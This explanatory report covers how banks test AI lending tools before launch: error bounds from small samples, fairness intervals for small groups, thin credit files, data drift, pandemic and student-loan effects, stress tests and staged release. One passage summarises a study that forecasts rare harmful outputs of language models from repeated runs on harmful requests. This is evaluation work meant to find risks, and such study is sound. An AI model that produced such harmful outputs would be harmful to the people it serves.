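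Reviewers have to recognise failures. If they notice only half of the wrong decisions, the limit doubles to 1%. If developers correct faults found during the test, they need a fresh sample before applying the rule.

Even when all the assumptions hold, 3/n is a cautious limit, not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such limits can mislead people who use them in later decisions. For example, an old tool might have made 60 errors in 30,000 cases, a rate of 0.2%, while its replacement made none in 600. A committee that compares 0.2% with the new tool's limit of 0.5% would keep the old tool only because staff have tested the new one on fewer cases. The paper recommends using everything already known about the likely rate and reporting the full uncertainty.

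### Small groups

The same problem affects tests for unequal outcomes. In a test of 10,000 applicants, 100 belong to one group. The tool approves 60% of them and 70% of the other 9,900. The adverse impact ratio, the first approval rate divided by the second, is 0.86. That is above the four-fifths threshold, but with only 100 people in the group, chance could have changed the ratio substantially.

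Testers usually calculate the interval on a logarithmic scale, because a ratio can't fall below zero but has no upper limit. The standard error combines each group's refusal rate with the number of people approved:

standard error of the log ratio = √(0.40/60 + 0.30/6,930) ≈ 0.082

The 95% interval, found by dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.082), or about 1.17, runs from about 0.73 to 1.01. That range includes ratios well below the four-fifths threshold as well as equal approval rates, so the test shows neither a breach of the threshold nor equal treatment.

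This result is also close enough to the line that the choice of method matters. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) test the difference between approval rates instead of their ratio. With these figures, their large-sample method puts the gap between 0.4 and 19.6 percentage points, a range that just excludes zero. A bank should therefore choose its method in advance, when it sets its pass marks.

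Testing about 550 members of the group would narrow the interval to between 0.80 and 0.92 if the approval rates stayed the same, which would be enough to establish a real gap. But if the group makes up 1% of applicants, the bank would need about 55,000 applications to include that many.

The law on hiring already makes some allowance for sample size. Under the four-fifths guideline in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a gap that exceeds the threshold may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. A smaller gap may count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* calculated that the threshold alone would miss many real cases of discrimination and often flag fair practices. For example, if a tool approves 70% of people overall, the approval rate for a group of 20 will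 fall below four-fifths of that rate by chance about 11% of the time, even if the tool treats the group the same as everyone else.

### Combinations of characteristics

A tool may treat women and older applicants acceptably on average but do badly by older women. Checking such combinations shrinks the groups quickly. Here the group of 100 is divided further, with the same approval rate at each step:

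| Who is counted | Members | Approved | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole group | 100 | 60 | 0.73 to 1.01 |
| Women in the group | 50 | 30 | 0.68 to 1.08 |
| Women aged 62 or over | 10 | 6 | roughly 0.5 to 1.4 |

Ferrara and colleagues calculated how many refusals a small group needs before they count as evidence that the group is refused more often than people overall. If a tool refuses 30% of people overall, a group of ten needs at least six refusals. If it refuses 90%, even a group in which everyone is refused needs at least 35 members. For very small groups, they replace the usual formula with a simulation, which draws thousands of pairs of approval rates compatible with the data and gives the range containing the middle 95% of the gaps between them. This method handles small numbers properly, but the range is still wide.

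Testing many combinations also produces false alarms. Two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands make 40 combinations. If the tool treats all of them equally, testing each one at the 95% level will still flag about two.

Developers who then retrain the model to remove every apparent gap may be correcting noise. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) calls this fairness overfitting and proposes counting only the part of a gap that chance can't explain, which is 0.4 of the 10 percentage points in the example above. If the interval includes zero, the score is zero. A hurried reader could mistake that for proof of equal treatment, so "not established" would be a better label in a launch paper.

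Borderline results can change for trivial reasons, too. *Same Model, Different People* varied how computers carried out the models' arithmetic. One group of settings changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose interval included the threshold, but none of the other 43. A committee should therefore ask for the interval as well as the verdict.

### Averages and thin credit files

Rare cases have little effect on average accuracy. Suppose 2% of applications are unusual. The tool decides 96% of the ordinary applications correctly but only 46% of the unusual ones, for an overall accuracy of 95%. A new version gets 97% of the ordinary applications right and 20% of the unusual ones. Overall accuracy rises to 95.5%, which appears in the launch paper as an improvement.

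In lending, the best documented unusual cases are people with thin files, meaning credit records with few accounts or a short history. Many have too little recent information to get a credit score. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025) reports that 9.8% of American adults had a credit record but no score in December 2020, and another 2.7% had no record. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) puts the two groups' combined total at 32 million people. Kambara also corrects the CFPB's older estimate of adults without a record in 2010, from 11% to 5.8%.

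Credit scores are also less accurate for people whose credit files list few accounts. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied mortgage applicants using records from the credit bureau TransUnion. They checked whether applicants fell 90 days behind on other debts within 24 months, which let them include people who had been refused a mortgage. The AUC, which measures how well a score ranks risk, was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts.

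Blattner and Nelson then tried to close the accuracy gap between groups by training a separate model for each group and by giving minority and low-income applicants more weight in training. Neither made much difference, and adding records of payday loans didn't help either. About half of the gap came from what the files contained, including how many accounts they covered and whether they showed past defaults. A bank that finds a weak AUC for thin files therefore can't expect its developers to fix it by adjusting the model. It may need other information about these applicants, or tighter limits on what the tool decides alone.

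Averages can also hide who gets a decision that is hard to explain. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) combined a readable scorecard with an opaque correction and tested the result on East African survey data. The correction weighed heavily in decisions about men and women almost equally often, but it did so 32 percentage points more often for people with primary schooling or less than for people with more education. The model predicted who had a bank account, not who would default, so the result is evidence about a way of testing rather than about lending.

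Reporting results separately for thin files only partly solves the problem, because few of these borrowers appear in a test and even fewer default. A test on 10,000 loans might include 300 thin-file borrowers, 30 of whom default. An AUC of 0.72 based on 30 defaults has a 95% interval of roughly 0.61 to 0.83. The test also excludes refused applicants, and Mansouri shows that even unlimited data from the same lending process can leave a model's largest errors hidden.

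### Ways to learn more from few cases

The simplest remedy is to oversample, which means including more rare cases in the test than a random sample would contain. Instead of taking the 100 group members in this year's sample, the bank can search five years of applications for 1,000. Blattner and Nelson oversampled several disadvantaged groups for this reason. The bank must be able to identify group members in its records, and it has to assume that past applicants resemble future ones. It also has to weight the results by the true proportions before reporting an overall failure rate. If the tool fails on 10% of the rare cases and 2% of the others, a sample with 1,000 rare cases and 9,000 others would give a failure rate of 2.8%. If only 1% of actual applications are rare cases, the real rate is about 2.1%.

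Copying the same 100 files ten times adds no information. A tester who counted the copies as 1,000 people would get an interval of 0.81 to 0.90 and wrongly conclude that the ratio was safely above four-fifths.

Like scenarios written by staff, synthetic applications, which a computer generates to resemble real ones, show what the tool does with an unusual file but not whether the applicant would repay. A generator trained on 100 real borrowers can produce 10,000 artificial ones, but these contain no more evidence about repayment than the original 100.

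Statisticians can also adjust a small group's result towards the results of similar groups. Suppose the tool approves six of ten older women, while similar groups have an average approval rate of 68%. If the tester gives that average the weight of 40 people, the estimate becomes (6 + 0.68 × 40) ÷ 50, or about 66%. The adjusted estimate is often more accurate than the raw rate of 60%. But it assumes that the tool treats these ten women much like the other groups, which is what a discrimination test is supposed to find out, so the method is safer for forecasting defaults than for clearing a tool of unequal treatment.

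### Portfolios with hardly any defaults

Some portfolios, such as loans to governments or other banks, may go years without a default, but estimating their risk as zero would be reckless. *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Pluto and Tasche, 2005) proposed a cautious method for estimating this risk. *Probabilistic Overview of Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Grigutis, 2023) describes the method as widely used.

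In their example, a bank has 800 borrowers in three grades, with A the safest, and nobody defaulted last year. The method assumes the bank has ranked the grades correctly, so A can't be riskier than B or C. The worst case for A is that all three are equally risky, which lets the bank treat all 800 borrowers as evidence about A. The exact version of the rule of three then gives a limit of 0.37%. For B, the bank can use only the 700 borrowers in B and C, and for C, only the 300 in C.

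| Grade | Borrowers | 95% limit from this grade alone | 95% limit with Pluto and Tasche's method | Same, if defaults are correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2.95% | 0.37% | 1.31% |
| B | 400 | 0.75% | 0.43% | 1.45% |
| C | 300 | 0.99% | 0.99% | 2.78% |

The last column accounts for recessions, which hurt many borrowers at once. A year without defaults may mean only that the economy did well, so the limit for grade A more than triples. A longer record lowers the limit a great deal. After five years without a default, Pluto and Tasche's limit for A is 0.16% with this correlation included.

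The method assumes the ranking is correct, so it can't confirm it. The result also depends on the confidence level. For grade A without correlation, it ranges from 0.09% at 50% confidence to 0.86% at 99.9%. Pluto and Tasche favour moderate levels but leave the choice to expert judgement. They also advise against applying the method to a single grade in a portfolio that otherwise has plenty of data, and doubt that it adds much to validation. Compliance staff should therefore accept such a figure as a cautious assumption about losses, but not as evidence that the model works.

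### Forecasting rare outputs from near-failures

Running a language model repeatedly on the same input can also provide evidence about rare failures. An agent might read a payslip correctly 99 times and then enter the annual income as monthly, so repeated runs show which payslips come close to causing a failure.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such near-failures to predict what will happen with many more inputs. They estimate the probability p that each test input produces the unwanted output and convert it into a score, −log(−log p). The highest scores often fall close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of inputs, so the researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of inputs.

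Suppose the worst of 100 payslips has a 0.1% chance of being misread, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1% chance. The line then predicts about 5% for the worst of 10,000 and 13% for the worst of 100,000. No payslip in the test came near those figures.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on harmful requests to versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but even a forecast that close is imprecise. If the forecast is 1%, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Across their experiments on the worst request, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time.

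The forecast assumes that later inputs will resemble those in the test. A new payroll provider with a different payslip layout would break that assumption. The line is also based on only ten inputs, so a different sample can change it considerably. With a conventional scoring model, repeated runs reveal no near-failures, so testers would need another measure of how close each case came to failing.

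### Rare cases that nobody has listed

The method also requires someone to name the unwanted output in advance. Oversampling and synthetic cases have the same limitation, because a tester has to know which rare cases to look for or create. The bank can test for any rare case that someone can describe, however seldom it occurs.

Suppose the software checks an applicant's age by looking up their 18th birthday. For people born on 29 February, that date doesn't exist, so the software finds no valid age and refuses them. About 1 in 1,461 people have that birthday, so among 200,000 applicants the fault would affect about 137. A tester who thinks of leap years can find it with one invented application.

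If nobody thinks of leap years, the test will include an applicant born on 29 February only by chance. A random sample of 600 applications has about a one in three chance of including one, and the bank would need about 4,400 for a 95% chance. Even then, a reviewer has to notice that the refusal was wrong instead of assuming the applicant left the date of birth blank.

Unlike a list of scenarios, a random sample can catch faults of any kind. If a tool has 50 faults that each affect a different 1 in 10,000 applicants, its total failure rate is 0.5%, and a sample of 600 will contain three failures on average. If the sample contains no failures, the rule of three therefore gives an upper limit for the combined rate of all the faults that reviewers would recognise, including those nobody predicted, but it doesn't show what those faults are. A bank needs both tests, and it should add each unexpected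 failure in the random sample, along with close variations, to its list of scenarios.

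## Conditions that change after the test

A random sample of recent applications can show how often a tool fails on recent applicants. But a lender may use the tool for years, and the result may not hold when conditions change. Testers can detect some changes before launch, and they can at least work out what effect others would have.

### Four kinds of change

Different people may start to apply, a change statisticians call data drift. Suppose the bank advertises its car loan on a student website, and the share of borrowers under 25 rises from 2% to 20%. These borrowers may repay just as similar borrowers did in the past, but the bank has lent to too few of them to know much about how they repay.

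The meaning of the same data can also change, which is known as concept drift. A year without missed payments was a good sign in 2019, but in 2020 it could mean that the lender had let the borrower stop paying for six months.

The tool's decisions can change how people behave. If car dealers notice that customers with high card balances rarely get a loan, they may advise these customers to pay down their cards a week before applying and borrow the money again afterwards. A low card balance is then a less reliable sign that a customer will repay.

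Finally, the tool itself can change. The supplier of the software that reads payslips might install a new version that misreads some payslips the old one read correctly.

| Change | What a test before launch can find | What it cannot find |
|---|---|---|
| Different people apply | Differences between the training data and the latest applicants | How people repay if the bank has never lent to anyone like them |
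| The same data mean something else | Changes that already show in known outcomes; effects of an announced rule change | Changes since the newest known outcome |
| The tool's decisions change behaviour | Inputs that applicants could easily manipulate | How people will actually respond |
| The tool itself changes | Differences between versions the supplier has already released | Faults in later versions |

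Two changes can also hide each other's effects. After the 2008 financial crisis, mortgage lenders turned away riskier applicants, so fewer of their low-scoring borrowers defaulted. But the weak economy had made default more likely for any given borrower, according to *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers* (2025). Among borrowers with a FICO score below 706 in 2010, an older model predicted that 2.4% would default, and 2.77% did. Someone who watched only the default rate would have seen it fall and missed the model's underestimate.

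### The population stability index

Banks commonly check for data drift with the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of applicants in each score band with the share the bank expected:

PSI = sum over all bands of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

The expected shares usually come from the training data. The calculation needs no repayment data, so a bank can run it before launch on last month's applications. Here is an invented example with three bands:

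| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.04 |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Highest | 30% | 20% | −0.10 × ln(0.67) = 0.04 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.08 |

The customary alarm level is 0.1, so this result raises no alarm. Yet if the tool refuses everyone in the lowest band, refusals have risen by half, from 20% to 30% of applications. Two executives of a lending-software company point out in a Hindustan Times opinion article that such cut-offs are only an industry convention.

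The index can also raise false alarms. With ten bands and only 100 applicants, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.09. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) therefore turns the index into a statistical test that accounts for chance. The paper also warns that one small band can dominate the total. A band that grows from 0.5% to 5% of applicants adds 0.10 to the index even if the others hardly change.

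Banks can also calculate the index for a single input. *CredWise* (2026) compared loans from 2007 to 2016 with later ones. The index for the share of card limits in use was 0.10 in 2017 and 0.33 in 2018, while the index for annual income stayed at or below 0.01. According to the paper, such figures do not show whether the model has become worse or why the input changed.

Suppose instead that the shares stay at 20%, 50% and 30%, but borrowers in every band default twice as often. Every difference in the formula is zero, so the index is zero. The AUC may barely change either. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) warns that a lender can misprice loans this way while its ranking appears intact.

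In *Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring*, Breeden (2025) found that American mortgages from 2006 to 2008 and from 2022 to 2024 were riskier than others with similar credit scores. He attributes this to sudden shifts in interest rates, which changed who wanted to borrow in ways the usual data did not show.

### What the pandemic did to bank models

During the financial crisis, American mortgage delinquencies rose from 2% to 8%. In the first seven months of the pandemic they fell from 3% to 1.8%, although unemployment reached almost 15% (Fortune, 2021). Households received stimulus cheques, and lenders granted forbearance, which let borrowers postpone payments.

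Many banks' models linked losses to unemployment, so they forecast losses that did not come. In *Credit card loss forecasting*, Sengupta and Wheeler (2024) built typical models of this kind on 2008–2018 data from the largest American card banks and applied them to 2019–2021. Two changes reduced the errors significantly: adding economic measures beyond the labour market, and making the models respond to lasting changes instead of brief swings. The researchers chose these changes knowing what had happened in 2020, so a bank in 2019 might not have picked them. *From one extreme to another*, an article on Risk.net, reports that when economies recovered, the models forecast too few losses and banks corrected the forecasts by hand.

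Those models forecast losses for whole portfolios. Breeden examined scores for individual borrowers, using Fannie Mae mortgages and counting a borrower as in default after 60 days of missed payments. The table shows how well the scores ranked borrowers, as Gini coefficients:

| Period tested | Score built on 2016–17 | Score built on 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 2018–19 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
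| 2020–21 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 2022–23 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

A bank that built its score on 2016–17 data and tested it on 2018–19 data would have seen performance drop by only 0.01 and reasonably called the score stable. Performance then fell by another 0.13 in 2020–21. Retraining would barely have helped, since even a score built on 2020–21 data reached only 0.47 in that period. Forbearance had hidden many of the missed payments that the score was meant to predict.

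Breeden raised the figure for 2020–21 to 0.73 or more by adjusting for each month's conditions. But his test used the actual conditions, which nobody could have known before launch. The method is more useful for cleaning pandemic data before training a new model.

Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, report that about 35% of banks in an August 2020 Bank of England survey saw a negative effect on the performance of their machine-learning models. The survey covered 32 banks, according to Central Banking's *Covid-19 highlighted machine learning model limits*. It classed the effect only as "small" or "large", and it included models for purposes other than lending, such as fraud detection. At the time, hardly any loan made during the pandemic could have had a known 24-month outcome.

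Testers in 2019 could not have been expected to forecast a pandemic with generous relief for borrowers. But a careful tester could have noticed that the evidence linking unemployment to default came largely from one recession, and checked what the model would forecast if that link no longer held.

### The pause in student-loan reporting

The US government paused payments on federal student loans from early 2020 until September 2023. For another year, it required payments but did not report missed ones to credit bureaus. Missed payments began to appear in credit files in early 2025.

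The student loan payment pause raised credit scores without making anyone more likely to repay other debts. *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025), published on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, looked at borrowers who had been behind on a student loan in 2019 but not in default. Their median score rose from 501 to 575 within a year because the government marked their loans as current. The share of student-loan borrowers with scores below 620 fell from 36.3% in 2019 to 28.3% in 2024.

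When missed student loan payments began appearing on credit reports again, the share of student debt recorded as seriously delinquent jumped from below 1% to nearly 8% in a single quarter. More than 2.2 million borrowers saw their credit scores fall by over 100 points, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025). Many had missed payments for months, but lenders could not see this in their files.

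The car-loan tool's training loans date from July 2022 to June 2023, when student-loan payments were paused. Its out-of-time test uses loans from the following year, when missed student-loan payments still went unreported. Both sets contain at most a few recent student-loan delinquencies, so the test cannot show how well the tool handles them. The tool launches in January 2027, when millions of credit files contain a recent student-loan delinquency.

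It is unclear how much weight a lender's model should give a student-loan default. *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) reports that nearly 40% of newly defaulted student-loan borrowers who also had a car loan were behind on the car loan, so the default is relevant to a car lender. But more than three-quarters of the new defaulters had been up to date, or had owed no payment, in 2019. A model trained on people who defaulted before the pandemic may therefore misjudge them.

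### What a careful tester could have known

Unlike the pandemic, the return of reporting had a date. In March 2025, before the figures for the first quarter came out, New York Fed researchers used data from 2016 to 2019 to estimate how far scores would fall. They were close:

| Score before the missed payments | Average drop in 2016–2019 | Average drop in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 620 | 87 | 74 |
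| 620 to 719 | 143 to 165 | 140 |
| 720 or above | 165 to 171 | 177 |

They were less accurate about how many people would be affected. They expected more than 9 million borrowers to see significant drops in the first half of 2025, but about 5.6 million became newly delinquent in the first quarter. By May 2026, more than 17% of student-loan borrowers, or over 7 million people, had been at least 90 days late at some point since reporting resumed.

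A tester in autumn 2024 could have made similar estimates, because the Department of Education published how much of the debt was overdue, but could not have known which of the bank's applicants were behind on payments. To find such cases, compliance staff can ask developers which entries in the data depend on a temporary rule and when that rule ends.

The answer for a January 2027 launch should include the roughly 7 million borrowers who were in SAVE, a repayment plan that has closed. Very few of them had resumed payments by May 2026, and a second wave of defaults may follow once they have owed payments for nine months.

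A change in credit bureau data can affect a bank's car loans, credit cards and mortgages at once if all its models use that data. The Federal Reserve and other US banking agencies advise banks to assess the combined risk from models that share data or assumptions. A committee that reviews one launch at a time could easily miss that combined risk.

### Decisions that change the applicants

Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses lending as an example. If a model rates a customer as risky, the bank charges more, and the higher payments make default more likely. On a $15,000 car loan over five years, a rate of 18% instead of 9% adds about $70 a month. Developers can reduce this problem by predicting default at each interest rate the bank might offer. They have a harder time with customers who change their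 behaviour because of the model, such as by paying down their cards for a week.

A prediction can also prevent the outcome it describes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that identifies a patient as likely to return and arranges extra care, which keeps the patient from returning. A bank might call borrowers whom its model rates as risky and agree on smaller instalments. If more of them then repay, a later model trained on these loans could rate the same people as safe, and the bank might stop calling.

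*Simulating Eutopia* (2026) explains that standard credit datasets are snapshots taken under one fixed approval rule, so they can't show how applicants will respond when a new tool changes that rule. Trying out rules that the lender expects to harm a protected group would be unethical and could break fair-lending law. The paper therefore uses a simulation in which each group's willingness to apply depends on the decisions its members have seen.

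This kind of response can make an adverse impact ratio look better while a group loses access to credit. Suppose the tool approves 540 of 1,000 Black applicants (54%) and 72% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.75. People hear about these results, and the next year only 600 Black people apply, mostly those with strong credit files. The tool approves 432 of them, or 72%, so the ratio rises to 1.00 even though Black borrowers receive 108 fewer loans. Staff should therefore record how many people from each group apply as well as how many are approved.

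### Whether fairness at launch lasts

Lenders' decisions can also create a gap between groups that did not exist at launch. *FairSense* (2025) describes a lending system that starts with equal approval rates for two groups. Over time, its decisions lower the credit scores of one group, whose members then find it harder to borrow. The example is a simulation, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

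*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) examines what happens to fairness measures when one group starts to default more often. It proves that the tool's error rates within each group stay the same, as long as people who repay still resemble those who repaid before, and likewise for people who default. Other fairness measures can change even though the model has not.

Suppose a tool refuses 70% of the people who would default and 20% of those who would repay, in both groups. A factory closure then raises the default rate in group A:

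| | Would default | Refused | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A at launch | 10% | 25% | 75% |
| Group B, at launch and later | 10% | 25% | 75% |
| Group A after the closure | 30% | 35% | 65% |

The error rates are still equal, but the adverse impact ratio has fallen from 1.00 to 0.87, below the 0.90 threshold that Relman Colfax used. Whether the tool has become less fair depends on the measure, so a bank should decide before launch which measures it will follow. The proof also relies on a condition that a recession can easily break, because people who lost their jobs last month may default even though their credit files still look excellent.

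*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) claims that organisations typically audit such systems once, at launch, and rarely monitor them afterwards. It describes a credit model that a lender retrains after six months. Overall accuracy, the figure on the business dashboard, stays the same, but the gap between groups grows beyond the level that would have stopped the launch.

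### Equal test scores, different results later

Two models can do equally well on a holdout test and still behave differently when conditions change. D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification in 2020. According to *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), it arises when the data, training method and tests leave room for many models that ordinary validation cannot tell apart. This is common in credit decisions because default depends partly on events that no data can predict. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises D'Amour and colleagues' practical conclusion that stress tests, rather than accuracy on held-out cases, should determine which model is credible.

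Two car-loan models might both have an AUC of 0.80 even though one relies heavily on current income and the other on ten years of repayments. In a stable economy, the same people tend to do well on both measures. If a recession cuts many incomes, the models will rate different applicants as good risks, and the bank could not have predicted this from the AUC.

Models trained in the same way can perform differently by chance when conditions change. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, trained models on Fannie Mae mortgages granted up to 2005 and tested them on mortgages from 2007 to 2009. Among 2004 mortgages, 1.3% went at least 90 days past due within the two-year outcome window, compared with 9.8% of those from 2007. On the crisis loans, AUC differed by 0.014 between models that were identical except for their random seed, a number that sets the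 random choices during training. Adding three measures of how closely borrowers kept to their repayment schedule reduced the difference to 0.001 and raised the AUC by 0.016. Tan's models score loans that are already a year old, so a lender could not use these measures for new applicants. It could still train its own model with several seeds and check whether the results are similar on its hardest test.

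*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that a model that was among the best remains among the best after a small change in who applies, although all of the best models may get worse. The theorem guarantees that a model stays within 2 percentage points of the best error rate only if the shift is at most 0.00005 on a scale related to the PSI. The shift in the three-band example, which raised no alarm, measures 0.04 on that scale, about 800 times as much. Good models may well remain among the best after larger shifts, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

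### Stress tests before launch

A stress test runs the tool under conditions that have not occurred since its training, or that the bank fears but has not seen. Three methods suit a credit tool.

Reweighting counts some past borrowers more than others to estimate what would happen if the mix of borrowers changed. Suppose 200 of 10,000 past borrowers were under 25, and 12% of them defaulted, compared with 4% of the others. Overall, 4.2% defaulted. To estimate the default rate if under-25s made up 20% of borrowers, the tester counts each of them ten times and each of the others about 0.82 times. The expected default rate rises to 5.6%. This forecast depends on only 24 defaults by young borrowers, so the plausible range is about 4.7% to 6.5%. It also assumes that new young borrowers will repay like past ones, so reweighting accounts for data drift but not concept drift.

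A tester can replay a past recession by training the model on loans from before a downturn and checking it on loans that went through one, as Tan did. This can change which version of a model looks better. When Tan added unemployment and house prices as ordinary inputs, the AUC rose by 0.017 in a test that mixed loans from all years, but fell by 0.002 on the crisis loans. Unemployment had never exceeded 5.6% in the training data, but it reached 10% in the crisis. A committee that saw only the mixed-year result would have chosen the version that did worse on the crisis loans.

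A bank needs old data to do this, but records of newer inputs, such as current-account transactions, may not go back to 2008. *Forecasting Credit Card Portfolio Losses in the Great Recession*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found that models built on data without a downturn can severely underpredict losses, and that the choice of scenario can change the projected loss dramatically. The next crisis may also differ from the last one. A bank that tested its model in 2019 against 2008 conditions would have prepared for mortgage delinquencies to quadruple, but in 2020 they fell by 40%.

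Altering inputs is the simplest method. Before student-loan reporting resumed, a tester could have taken 10,000 recent applications, found the 1,500 with a federal student loan and added a missed payment to 15% of those. If the tool then refused 130 people it had approved before, the bank would know roughly how many customers it might lose and could check their refusal letters. The tester should not pick the files entirely at random, because 57% of those who fell behind in early 2025 already had scores below 620, and the tool might have refused many of them anyway. Like any scenario test, this does not show whether those people would repay the loan.

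All three methods estimate what would happen if conditions changed, but not how likely the change is. A bad result therefore does not by itself justify stopping a launch, and a good one covers only the scenarios that somebody chose. A committee can avoid part of this problem by starting with the loss it could not accept and working out how large a change would cause it. The car loans stop making money at a default rate of about 9%, so a bank that expects 5% can absorb a rise of about 80%. In Tan's mortgage data, the default rate rose more than sevenfold between the 2004 and 2007 loans.

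### When the supplier changes the tool

A bank can't test a version of a tool that doesn't exist yet, but it can prepare for one. Updates may be hard to notice. In May 2026, the New York Fed's researchers switched some of their charts from one brand of credit score to another, VantageScore 4.0, and explained the effect in a technical paper. The same person can have different scores under the two systems, so a lender that makes the same switch but keeps its cut-off at 620 has changed its lending policy, perhaps without anyone deciding to. The résumé experiment by Gao and his co-authors suggests that switching to a newer version of a language model can even reverse a gap between groups.

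In its draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), published in June, the Reserve Bank of India told lenders to consider how a supplier's updates might change a model's behaviour and to limit what may update automatically. Lenders would define what counts as a material change, and any such change would restart validation and approval. The bank also asked lenders to test AI models under unusual or stressed conditions.

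The final text of 3 December gives lenders more freedom. Kumari (2026) reports in *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards* that lenders who cannot see the design or training data of a supplier's model may test its outputs against benchmarks set in advance, compare past predictions with outcomes, and check that results are stable. In exceptional circumstances, they may use a model before validating it, according to Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility*. The central bank set no deadline for adopting the principles, but lenders remain accountable for the results of models they buy.

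Checking outputs works well for updates because the bank can compare the new version with the old one without fully understanding either. Before launch, staff can save 1,000 test applications, including scenarios written by lawyers and compliance staff, along with the tool's decisions and reason codes. They can then run the same applications through every new version. If 40 decisions change, staff can read all 40 files before the new version decides a real application, provided the contract lets the bank keep the old version running until then.

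## What pilots and staged release add

Testing a new version on saved applications shows how it handles old files, but not whether live data arrive complete, how underwriters respond to the tool's recommendations or what customers do next. A bank can find out some of this by gradually giving the tool influence over real decisions.

### From a shadow run to full use

In a shadow run, the tool scores live applications while the old process still makes every decision. Suppose the car-loan tool does this for a month and 16,700 people apply. The team finds that 6% of files reach the model without an income figure, compared with 1% in the training data, because the bank's new mobile app doesn't pass that field on. Tests on past loans could not have found this fault, since the app didn't exist when the bank made those loans. The tool also disagrees with the old process about 2,200 applicants, and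 staff can read a sample of their files before the tool's decisions affect anyone. But the bank doesn't learn whether applicants approved only by the tool would repay, because the old process denies them loans.

In a pilot, the bank uses the tool in real decisions for a limited time or at a few branches, then decides whether to continue. In a staged release, the tool starts with a small share of cases and gets more if it meets conditions that the bank set in advance. If the tool handles 5% of applications, a fault that affects 1 applicant in 100 would affect about 8 people a month, instead of 167 at full release. But rare faults are harder to detect in a small share. By the rule of three, 835 applications without a fault rule out only failure rates above about 0.4%. The bank should draw the 5% at random, because a manager who chooses the branches will probably choose those with experienced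 staff and simple applications.

A random comparison assigns each application by chance to the new tool or the old process. Both groups face the same economy, so a difference beyond what chance can explain comes from the process. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports such an experiment comparing automated and human underwriting of car loans. The automated loans earned 10.2% more profit, and their default rate was 6.8% lower. An earlier version of the paper reports a sample of 140,000 applications and attributes the gap mainly to more complex loans.

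Few lenders could repeat this experiment. If 5% of borrowers default under the old process, a 6.8% reduction brings the rate to 4.66%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a bank would need about 62,000 loans in each group and would then have to wait 24 months. A smaller experiment can still reveal a serious mistake, since about 2,200 loans in each group would be enough to detect a rise from 5% to 7%. The bank should compare profit per application as well as defaults per loan, because a tool can achieve a low default rate by refusing many people who would have repaid.

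| Step | What it adds | Who bears the risk | What it still can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Faults in live data; disagreements with the old process | Almost nobody | How staff and customers respond; whether newly approved people repay |
| Pilot | Reviewers' behaviour, complaints, practical problems | Everyone in the pilot | Whether a change in results comes from the tool or from the period |
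| Staged release | Faults that appear in real decisions, while few people are affected | A small share of applicants at first | Rare faults; effects that need full scale, such as dealers learning what the tool rewards |
| Random comparison | The difference the tool itself makes | Whichever group gets the worse process | Small differences, unless the sample is very large |

All four are slow to produce evidence about loans. A three-month pilot ends before any of its borrowers can fall 90 days behind on a monthly instalment. Welfare investigators can find out much sooner whether the tool was right, and the best-documented pilot comes from welfare.

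### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers were doing this by hand, and more than half of the investigations they triggered found no wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of justified ones and less bias. It gave its code and several versions of the model to reporters from the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Their account appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

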